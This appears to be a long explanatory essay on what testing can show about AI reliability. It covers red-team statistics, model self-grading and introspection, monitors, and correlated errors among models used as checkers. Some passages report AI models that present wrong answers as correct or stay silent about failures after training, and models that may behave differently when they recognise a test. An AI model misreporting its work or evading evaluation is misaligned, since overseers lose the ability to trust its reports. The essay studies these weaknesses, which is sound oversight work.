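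Mayo also considers whether a low prior probability could replace severity. Suppose a drug trial finds no benefit, and the researchers search through subgroups of patients until they find one that did better on the drug. A Bayesian can discount the finding by calling it improbable from the start. Mayo says the problem is instead that the search would probably have turned up a subgroup like this even if the drug were useless. With 20 independent subgroups and a 5% chance of a false positive in each, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The evidence for the hypothesis would therefore be poor even if the hypothesis had been quite plausible beforehand.

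Mayo is right about searches like this one, but base rates still matter for Isaac. Severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, and finding the probability that the claim is true also requires prior odds. A tester can report severity even when nobody has a credible prior, which is the usual situation with a new AI model.

### What a clean run rules out

Many evaluations end with zero failures. If a system fails each trial independently with probability *p*, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is the probability of a miss, so a clean run supports, with severity 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the claim that the failure rate is below *p*.

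To find the failure rate that a clean run rules out with a severity of 95%, we set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *np* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. One failure in *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

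It is easy to read too much into the bound. A system that fails 0.5% of the time, half the bound, has a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. The rule also doesn't establish a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Someone who initially considered all rates equally likely could conclude almost exactly that, but not someone with good reason to expect failures. The calculation also assumes that the testers report every run. A developer who repeats a 300-trial test until one run is clean has a much higher chance of a miss than (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

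### Systems that must almost never fail

Regulators commonly expect an airliner's flight controls to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument about software in 1993, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and also gave a Bayesian version. Suppose we start with no information, treating all failure rates as equally likely, and then observe *t* hours without a failure. The probability that the system survives another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). When *s* equals *t*, this is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure give us an even chance of a thousand more, which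 is far fewer than a billion.

A more favourable starting belief improves the result, but then most of the confidence comes from the belief instead of the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence for such a belief, including good engineering practice and models of how a system's parts combine. They concluded that this evidence raises the reliability engineers can demonstrate, but not enough to reach these targets. Their calculation favours testing because they assume that test conditions match real use, testers notice every failure and nobody changes the software in the meantime.

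### Kaur's limits on red-team evidence

The same arithmetic applies to AI models. In the July preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a developer learns when a model gives no harmful answers to a set of harmful requests. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company that may have a commercial interest in what the preprint says about red teaming. But readers can check the formulas, and the figures below are correct when recomputed. Kaur does not claim that the mathematics is new, and credits the underlying bound to a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand.

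Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model is unsafe and gives harmful answers at a rate *p*ᵤ with the hypothesis that it is acceptable and gives them at a lower rate *p*ₛ. If none of *n* prompts draws a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, passing all 520 gives a ratio of (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77. This lowers the probability that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 44% for someone who initially thought the hypotheses equally likely. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability falls to about 7%.

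This comparison is more demanding than the rule of three because the alternative to the unsafe model is also imperfect. A model with a 1% harm rate has a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure. If the only alternative is a model that never fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.05, and a pass is strong evidence against the 1% model. A model with a 0.5% harm rate would pass 22% of the time, so the likelihood ratio between the two imperfect models is about 0.22, and a pass is weaker evidence.

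The number of clean prompts needed depends on the harm rate and the standard of evidence. The last three columns below compare a model at the given rate with one at half that rate.

| Harm rate | Miss probability below 5% | Odds of "unsafe" halved | Odds cut tenfold | Odds cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
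| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur derives the standard from how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose that deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, a clean run has to cut the odds that it is unsafe a hundredfold before deployment is worthwhile, which takes 915 prompts at a 1% harm rate. Unlike severity, this calculation includes the prior probability that the model is unsafe, so a regulator who starts out more suspicious needs more prompts.

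For any budget of prompts, there is a harm rate below which no clean run can meet the standard. If the standard is to halve the odds and the budget is 100,000 prompts, this boundary is ln 2/(100,000 × 0.5), or about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that below this rate, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is below the boundary, because the true rates are largely unmeasured. The budget is also a choice, and a developer able to run a million independent prompts would lower the boundary by a factor of ten.

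Kaur's most surprising claim is that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is less surprising at rates of 1% and 0.5%, because among 520 prompts we would expect about five harmful answers from the worse model and between two and three from the better one. A single harmful answer then favours the better model, with a likelihood ratio of 0.15, and zero harmful answers favour it more strongly. When the better model's rate is half the worse model's, a single failure counts against the model only if the worse model's rate is below about 0.27%. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio for a single failure is 1.54, which makes it stronger evidence than a clean run.

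The preprint also audits eight evaluation suites, ranging from 250 to 2,100 items. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to keep the probability of a miss below 5% at a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. Comparing two models takes more data than setting a bound for one. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and the suites' chances range from 15% to 59%. Kaur says they fall "several orders of magnitude short" for rare harms. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the largest suite would need 66 times as many prompts to halve the odds, and the smallest would need about 3,700 times as many to cut them a hundredfold.

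The audit does not rank the suites. The calculation uses only one fact about each suite, its size, and Kaur assumes the harm rates. The suites also measure different things. The 250 items from XSTest are safe requests that a model should answer, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz.

All these figures assume that the prompts are independent, which is doubtful, because benchmarks often contain many variants of one template. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent prompts, too few for the 5% standard even at a 1% harm rate. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling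 the dependence directly.

Published results often lack the details needed for either approach. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 says that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the harm rate per prompt, at between 0.3% and 3.1%, but not the rate per response, which matters more to users.

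Independent prompts may still be unrepresentative. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot requests and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. Without an assumption linking benchmark prompts to real requests, a benchmark run with no failures puts no upper limit on how often the system causes harm in use. However, the real requests were mostly ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble actual attacks.

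### Why attack success rate is the wrong measure

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the proportion of attempts that get a harmful answer. A high rate suggests a powerful test, but Kaur shows that the rate alone doesn't justify concluding that a model which withstands the attack is safe. That conclusion also depends on how often the attack succeeds against acceptable models.

Suppose that an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It then fails against 10% and 90% of them respectively, so a failed attack has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If unsafe models fail on 0.1% of benchmark prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, a model would need to pass about 4,400 prompts in a row to reduce the odds as much.

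Now suppose that the attack still succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but succeeds against 85% of acceptable ones. The ratio for a failed attack is then 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. Five independent failures give 0.67⁵, or 0.13, which is still weaker evidence than one failure of the first attack. If both rates were 90%, the ratio would be 1, and neither failed nor successful attacks would help us distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones, however many we ran. A successful attack would still show that this model can produce the harmful answer.

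These rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate the rate against unsafe models, a red team needs a model it knows is unsafe. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. Estimating the rate against acceptable models is harder, since someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured rates will also make a failed attack seem like stronger evidence of safety than it is.

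Kaur warns against counting each message in an attack as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting over, preferably with a different expert.

### A null result with its limits stated

Researchers can show the limits of a null result by reporting the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study would have a good chance (usually 80%) of finding. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, August 2026) does this in a study of AI agents whose tools return wrong information without an error message. The study's monitor checks each tool result against patterns in earlier data. If a price is negative, for example, the monitor attaches a warning that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could try. In the main experiment, four models completed 28.1% of the tasks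 with the warnings, up from 10.9% without them.

Several control experiments then showed no difference. In one, agents completed 40 of 114 runs when the warning described the specific problem and 43 of 114 when it only advised caution. Panthi and Abdelfattah report a minimum detectable effect of 18 percentage points for this control, and between 17 and 23 points across the six controls in their power analysis. They write that "null results cannot be interpreted as equivalence". The improvement in the main experiment was only 17 points, so these controls could easily have missed an effect that mattered.

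The minimum detectable effect, like power, depends on a study's design and not on its result. The 95% interval for the difference between the two warnings runs from 11 points in favour of the general one to 6 points in favour of the specific one. This is evidence against a large advantage for the specific warning, but a small one remains possible. In another control, the agents used tools with no planted errors and completed 74 of 114 runs both with and without the monitor. Although the totals were equal, five runs succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it.

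## Can a system check its own reliability?

Roxanne wants to know whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember when she last filled it, so everything she knows about the fuel comes from the gauge. Jonathan Vogel introduced the case in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). Melchior (2014), in *A Generality Problem for Bootstrapping and Sensitivity*, reproduces Vogel's outline of her reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

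1. The tank is full. (She learns this from the gauge.)
2. The gauge reads F. (She sees this.)
3. So the gauge reads F and the tank is full.
4. So the gauge is accurate on this occasion.
5. She repeats these steps on other days.
6. So the gauge is reliable.

After ten days Roxanne has recorded ten correct readings out of ten. She would have the same record if the needle were stuck at F. If the tank were only a quarter full on the sixth day, the gauge would still read F, so Roxanne would believe that the tank was full and count the reading as correct. A needle that moved at random would also produce a perfect record, because she compares each reading only with itself.

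A genuine record of ten correct readings would be excellent evidence that a gauge works. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) considers a gauge that gives one of five possible readings at random. The probability that it would be right ten days running is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Roxanne's procedure, however, is certain to produce a perfect record whether or not the gauge works, so her record has a likelihood ratio of 1.

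### Easy knowledge and epistemic circularity

Vogel meant the case as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If Roxanne's gauge does work, reliable processes produce her belief about the tank, her belief about what the gauge reads, and the inferences she draws from those two beliefs. Reliabilism seems to imply that she ends up knowing that her gauge is reliable, although she has done nothing to find out.

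Stewart Cohen argued that the problem is wider and affects any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source without first knowing that it is reliable, since they could then use its outputs to conclude that it is reliable. Philosophers call this the problem of easy knowledge. Using a source to establish its own reliability has an older name, epistemic circularity, which William Alston discussed in a 1986 article of that title.

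*Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification* (Sosna, 2021) gives the example of someone who doubts their eyesight, looks at the desk, sees a mug and concludes that their eyesight is working. This would not persuade anybody who shared the doubt, and the same reasoning would vindicate a crystal ball. Richard Fumerton argues for banning such reasoning. But any test of our senses seems to use our senses, so a ban may leave us with no justified belief that they are reliable. James Van Cleve prefers to accept some circular reasoning to avoid that result.

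The ban matters little for a fuel gauge, because Roxanne can check the gauge by filling the tank at a pump and seeing how many litres it takes. Most systems that people test can also be checked from outside, though this may be expensive.

### Where Roxanne goes wrong

Roxanne's reasoning is an example of bootstrapping, which Melchior classifies as a monotonous method. He concludes that checking a source requires a second source that is "modally independent" of it, meaning roughly that the second would not go wrong in all the same circumstances as the first. For example, a second dial wired to the same float in the tank would not qualify.

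Melchior had earlier doubted that sensitivity could explain the flaw, because closely related beliefs can differ in sensitivity (*The heterogeneity problem for sensitivity accounts*, 2015). If the gauge works, Roxanne's belief that it reads F and the tank is full is sensitive. Her belief that the gauge is not wrongly reading F is insensitive, like the friend's belief that she is not mistaken about Omar's shoes. The first claim entails the second, so this is another violation of closure. Melchior now holds that this problem does not affect checking, because trying to check a belief by reasoning from that same belief is always insensitive. In any case, the insensitive claim is the one that matters to anyone testing the gauge, since a stuck needle would make it false.

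Barnett thinks that Roxanne goes wrong at step 1. If she were entitled to believe that the tank is full, it would be hard to stop her from concluding that the gauge is reliable. She could deduce that each reading was accurate, and an unreliable gauge would hardly ever be right ten times in a row. Since she plainly isn't entitled to that conclusion, she wasn't entitled to trust the first reading either. On this view, she would make the same mistake if she set off on a long drive because the gauge read F, so there is nothing special about using a questionable source to assess itself.

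Barnett also works out how far to trust a source of uncertain quality. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions and is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing. The probability that its next answer is correct is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½, or ¾. Barnett calls this the source's expected reliability and argues that our confidence in an ordinary answer should equal it. Someone who has ¾ confidence in each answer can ask a hundred questions without becoming more confident in the source, because ¾ is the confidence that even odds between "perfect" and "guessing" support. To be more confident than that in every answer, they would already have to think the source is probably perfect.

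This matters when the source is known to be fairly good. In another of Barnett's cases, Charles knows that his barometer is either 95% or 100% reliable, with even odds. He treats each reading as certain for a hundred days and then concludes that the barometer is perfect. Charles was entitled to believe the readings, so the complaint about Roxanne's first step doesn't apply to him. Barnett answers that Charles should have been 97.5% confident in each reading rather than certain. Melchior's diagnosis still applies without changes, because Charles would have logged a perfect record however good the barometer was.

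### Asking a source about itself

Barnett distinguishes bootstrapping from self-verification, in which someone asks a source whether it is reliable. His examples are set on an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. A visitor who asks an islander "Are you a knight?" might hear "no" from a fool, so the answer can carry some information, unlike Roxanne's log.

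Suppose Carol knows that islander A is equally likely to be a knight or a fool, and A claims to be a knight. A knight would always say this and a fool would say it half the time, so the probability that A is a knight is ½ ÷ (½ + ¼), or ⅔. In testing terms, being a fool is the failure, the claim is a pass, and the likelihood ratio of that pass is 0.5.

If A had instead said that another islander, B, was a knight, and B also had even odds of being one, Carol should be ¾ confident that B was a knight. A is equally reliable on both questions, but a fool who is wrong about himself has always claimed to be a knight. Barnett treats this as a statistical bias rather than a sign of vicious circularity, and its direction depends on the proportion of knights on the island. If only a quarter of the islanders were knights, A's claim about himself would raise the probability that he was a knight from 25%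 to 40%, while his claim about B would raise the probability that B was one to only about 36%.

Adding knaves makes self-verification much less useful. Suppose A is equally likely to be a knight, a fool or a knave. Knights and knaves both claim to be knights, so A's claim to be a knight raises the probability of each from ⅓ to 0.4 and lowers that of a fool to 0.2. The expected reliability of A's next answer is ½ both before and after the claim.

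Barnett and Melchior seem to disagree about Carol. Melchior requires a second, independent source, so on his view she has not checked anything. Barnett allows that A's answer should raise her confidence. The arithmetic supports Barnett, since the question identifies half of all fools and never mistakes a knight for a fool. But Carol can do this arithmetic only because she knows how fools answer, which she did not learn from A. If A had been her only source for how fools answer, she would have been in Roxanne's position.

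### Language models that grade their own answers

A language model can answer a question and then judge whether its answer was correct, and it can judge that it was wrong. But no known rule predicts how often a model endorses its own wrong answers, so researchers have to measure this by comparing its verdicts with an answer key. Once they have done so, the model's self-report has a known error rate. Without that comparison, a model's claim that it is right gives us no more reason to trust it than we already had.

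The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model gives its three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.5. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC is 1 if every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, 0 if every wrong answer ranks above every correct one, and 0.5 if all answers get the same confidence, because ties count as half.

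AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the cutoff for reporting a failure varies, so AUROC summarises performance across all cutoffs. It depends only on how the model ranks its answers by confidence, so a model that gives 99% confidence to all its correct answers and 98% to all its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, even though its percentages are badly calibrated.

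Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested five small open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge contains difficult questions that call for knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. After a model chose an answer, Phalod asked it whether the answer was correct and used the probability it gave to the word "True" as its confidence. A method that takes less compute skips this self-check and uses the probability the model assigned to the answer when choosing it. The table gives the AUROC for the self-check and for the stronger of Phalod's two main versions of the lower-compute method.

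| Model | ARC: self-check | ARC: answer probability | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

Qwen-7B's self-check on ARC gave the best result, which is good enough to use. The model got about 40% of all the questions wrong, but only 12% of the half on which its self-check was most confident. TinyLlama's self-check on TruthfulQA did worse than chance, ranking the wrong answer above the correct one in about 64% of pairs. Rewording the verification question raised Qwen-1.5B's score on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

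On TruthfulQA, the answer probability beat the self-check for every model and required no extra computation. The comparison is not exact, because a model's chosen answer sometimes differed between the two methods. Phalod suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning but not a fluent falsehood, though the two question sets differ in too many ways to establish this.

A more capable model is not necessarily a better judge of its own answers. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compared five models of different sizes on general, academic and medical questions, using nine ways of scoring confidence. The most accurate model did not have the highest AUROC on any of the three question sets. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 42% of the medical questions correctly and the much smaller Ministral-3-3B 20%, but their AUROCs with the simplest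 self-check were 0.64 and 0.65. On TruthfulQA, however, GPT-4.1 had a much higher AUROC, 0.71 compared with 0.57.

Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that the quality of self-assessment depends little on model size. But they chose the best of nine methods for each model and question set after seeing the results, which makes every model look better. Phalod found a large improvement between the two sizes of Qwen, so the effect of size is still unclear. An AUROC of 0.65 is modest, because it means the model ranks a wrong answer above a correct one in about a third of pairs.

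### Confidence stated during a task

Some AI agents state their confidence after each step of a task so that software can send them back when it drops. Theron (2026, *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*) tested whether stated confidence drops after a mistake. Four open models made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems, stating their confidence after each step in both that step and the solution so far. For problems that a model solved only some of the time, another model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first mistake by comparing the attempts with a reference solution. It found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions from an existing benchmark and agreed with a human check on 28 of 30 of the study's own attempts.

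The models' stated confidence was almost no help in finding the mistakes in the 2,017 attempts. At the step with the first mistake, their average confidence was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, AUROCs ranged from 0.500 to 0.561, where 0.5 is chance. Errors by the judge could have pushed the AUROCs towards 0.5, but they would hardly explain why confidence stayed so high.

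Llama-3.1-8B was the most responsive of the four. Its confidence in the solution fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of first mistakes and at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. If software treated such a fall as a failure report, the report would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. The absence of a fall would have a ratio of 0.95, so it would barely change the odds that the step was a mistake.

One of Theron's models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is the same Qwen-7B that had an AUROC of 0.886 in Phalod's study. Phalod asked about a finished answer and read a probability from inside the model, whereas Theron used numbers that the model wrote while working on a different kind of problem. A self-report's error rate therefore applies to a particular model, task and way of asking, and may not carry over to others.

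Theron also replaced the models' stated confidence with his own numbers and let them continue. After a mistaken step, the models recovered 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often when he wrote 10% than when he wrote 95%. They could evidently act on doubt that they had failed to express. But writing 10% after a correct step made them abandon sound reasoning and lowered the proportion of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. An outside monitor that raised doubts would therefore need a low false-alarm rate to do more good than harm.

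### Access to internal states

Theron changed the text that the models read. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, instead changed a model's internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, added that pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Because he knew what he had injected, he could check the model's report against it.

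Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. A positive report is therefore strong evidence of an injection. A denial has a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, so it is weak evidence that nothing is there. Anyone who relied on a model to report something unusual going on inside it would miss most cases, even if the model did as well as in this experiment.

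Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked 21 open models questions such as which of two sentences is grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. If a model has privileged access to its own states, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict the probabilities of a very similar model. The researchers found no such advantage.

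Both findings could be correct, because an artificially injected pattern is very different from ordinary knowledge of grammar, and the models were different too. A self-check can also be useful without privileged access. Qwen-7B may grade its science answers well simply because it knows some science, in which case its self-check is no better informed than a grade from another model with the same knowledge.

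### Admitting failure after training

Even a carefully measured error rate can become outdated when developers train the model further. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They began with a small Qwen model that already tended to admit failed attempts. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its performance on the puzzle, rewarding correct solutions but not admissions of failure.

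Feng and colleagues repeated this training 20 times with different random seeds. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the proportion of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. They presented a wrong answer as correct in 9% to 28% of all failures. In the remaining failures, they said nothing about having failed.

The proportion of failures a model reports is a detection rate, so we can calculate how the difference affects users. Suppose a model solves 40% of puzzles and never reports a failure when it has succeeded. If it reports 90% of its failures, an answer without a failure report has about a 13% chance of being wrong. If it reports 26%, the chance is about 53%. A user who tested the first model and then received the second as an update could trust answers without a failure report much less, but would see little change in puzzle scores.

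Very small differences in training changed how often a model admitted its failures. In one test, Feng and colleagues resumed training from the same half-trained model ten times, changing only the randomness in its later attempts. The ten resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures, the widest spread in eight such tests. Changing how the hardware grouped the calculations, which affects only the rounding, also changed the rate, which was 19% in one run and 85% in another.

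Training did not consistently make the models less forthcoming. On average they admitted 63% of failures, compared with 68% for the model they started from, and half of the 20 runs ended above that starting point. The behaviour seems to have varied because the reward did not constrain it. Use of a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question", varied just as widely when training gave no rule for it, but became almost perfectly consistent when a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it.

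Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour on failed attempts, but the small models then solved a smaller proportion of the puzzles. Larger models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, also varied widely in how often they admitted failure, but their puzzle scores varied more too. None of these experiments shows whether a model that said nothing had missed its mistake or had noticed it but not reported it.

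## When is a second checker independent of what it checks?

Roxanne can check her fuel gauge at a petrol pump because whatever makes the gauge stick does not affect the pump. Melchior requires this kind of modal independence of a second source, whether it is used to check a single verdict or general reliability. Nobody can check a newspaper's claim, for example, by reading a second copy of the same newspaper. Most real checkers share only some of the errors of what they check, so it helps to calculate how much a partial overlap weakens the check.

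### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose a checker shares the misconceptions behind a fraction *r* of a system's errors, so it always accepts those errors. Of the remaining errors, it misses a fraction *m* through faults of its own. Its miss rate is then *r* + (1 − *r*)*m*. If *m* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.5, the miss rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55, so the checker catches 90% of the remaining errors but only 45% of all errors.

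If *k* checkers all miss the same fraction *r* of errors, and each independently misses any other error with probability *m*, the probability that all of them miss an error is *r* + (1 − *r*)*m*ᵏ. The table uses *m* = 0.1.

| Errors shared with the system | Missed by one checker | Missed by all three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 19% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 55% | 50.05% |

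Extra checkers don't help with errors that all of them are prone to miss. Suppose three checkers all miss the same 1% of a system's errors, and each independently misses 10% of the rest. Together they miss about 1.1% of the errors, roughly eleven times as many as fully independent checkers would. If 10% of the system's answers are wrong and the checkers never reject a correct answer, an answer that passes three independent checkers has about a 0.01% chance of being wrong. If all three miss the same half of the errors, the chance is 5.3%.

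### How errors come to be shared

A checker shares the most errors with a system when both are the same model. Two different models can still learn the same false claim from overlapping training data. A programmer and a tester can also misread a specification in the same way. If both think "within 30 days" excludes the thirtieth day, the code will pass the tests despite the mistake.

Reference answers can also carry an error from one model to another. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) avoided the RewardBench 2 benchmark because its makers had taken some correct answers from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude. A judge from either model family could score well on those items by repeating mistakes the two models shared.

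None of these routes requires any contact between the people who build the system and the people who build the checker.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program from one specification and the computer follows the majority output. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions by using each to check the other, and assuming that both were right whenever they agreed.

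Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

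Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees at the chosen vertex. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all affected programs from both universities, so a shared teacher is an unlikely explanation.

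*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures partly to ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared failures in their experiment came from the specification, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its flaws. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. They also warned that their result came from one small program. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

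When the required reliability is very high, testing cannot establish whether two versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments could not justify assuming independence at this level, and that the other arguments for it were too weak to make it an axiom. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If they share just 1% of their failures, both will fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times too often for an airliner's flight controls. Ruling this out by testing the pair takes as many hours as testing a single program to the same standard.

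In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Using different languages did not remove the overlap. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

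The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) fit inside a circle of radius 2, while the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks like a plain mistake in geometry. Their explanation better fits a smaller group of failures, where the specification left open how to compare angles near a threshold.

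Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so voting was much less effective against mistakes that several programs shared.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

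*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs agreed on average 60% of the time when both models were wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some of the excess presumably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

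These percentages leave out questions that only one of the two models gets wrong, so they are not values of *r*. For example, if a judge is also wrong on half of the questions that the system gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the system on 60% of that half, it shares 30% of the system's errors.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

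Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, grading the others against its answers. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had given the same one. It lowered the scores of stronger models, which lost credit for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines whether judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and err independently, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of them. The paper's measure therefore divides the agreement beyond this chance level by the maximum possible agreement beyond it. If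 the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

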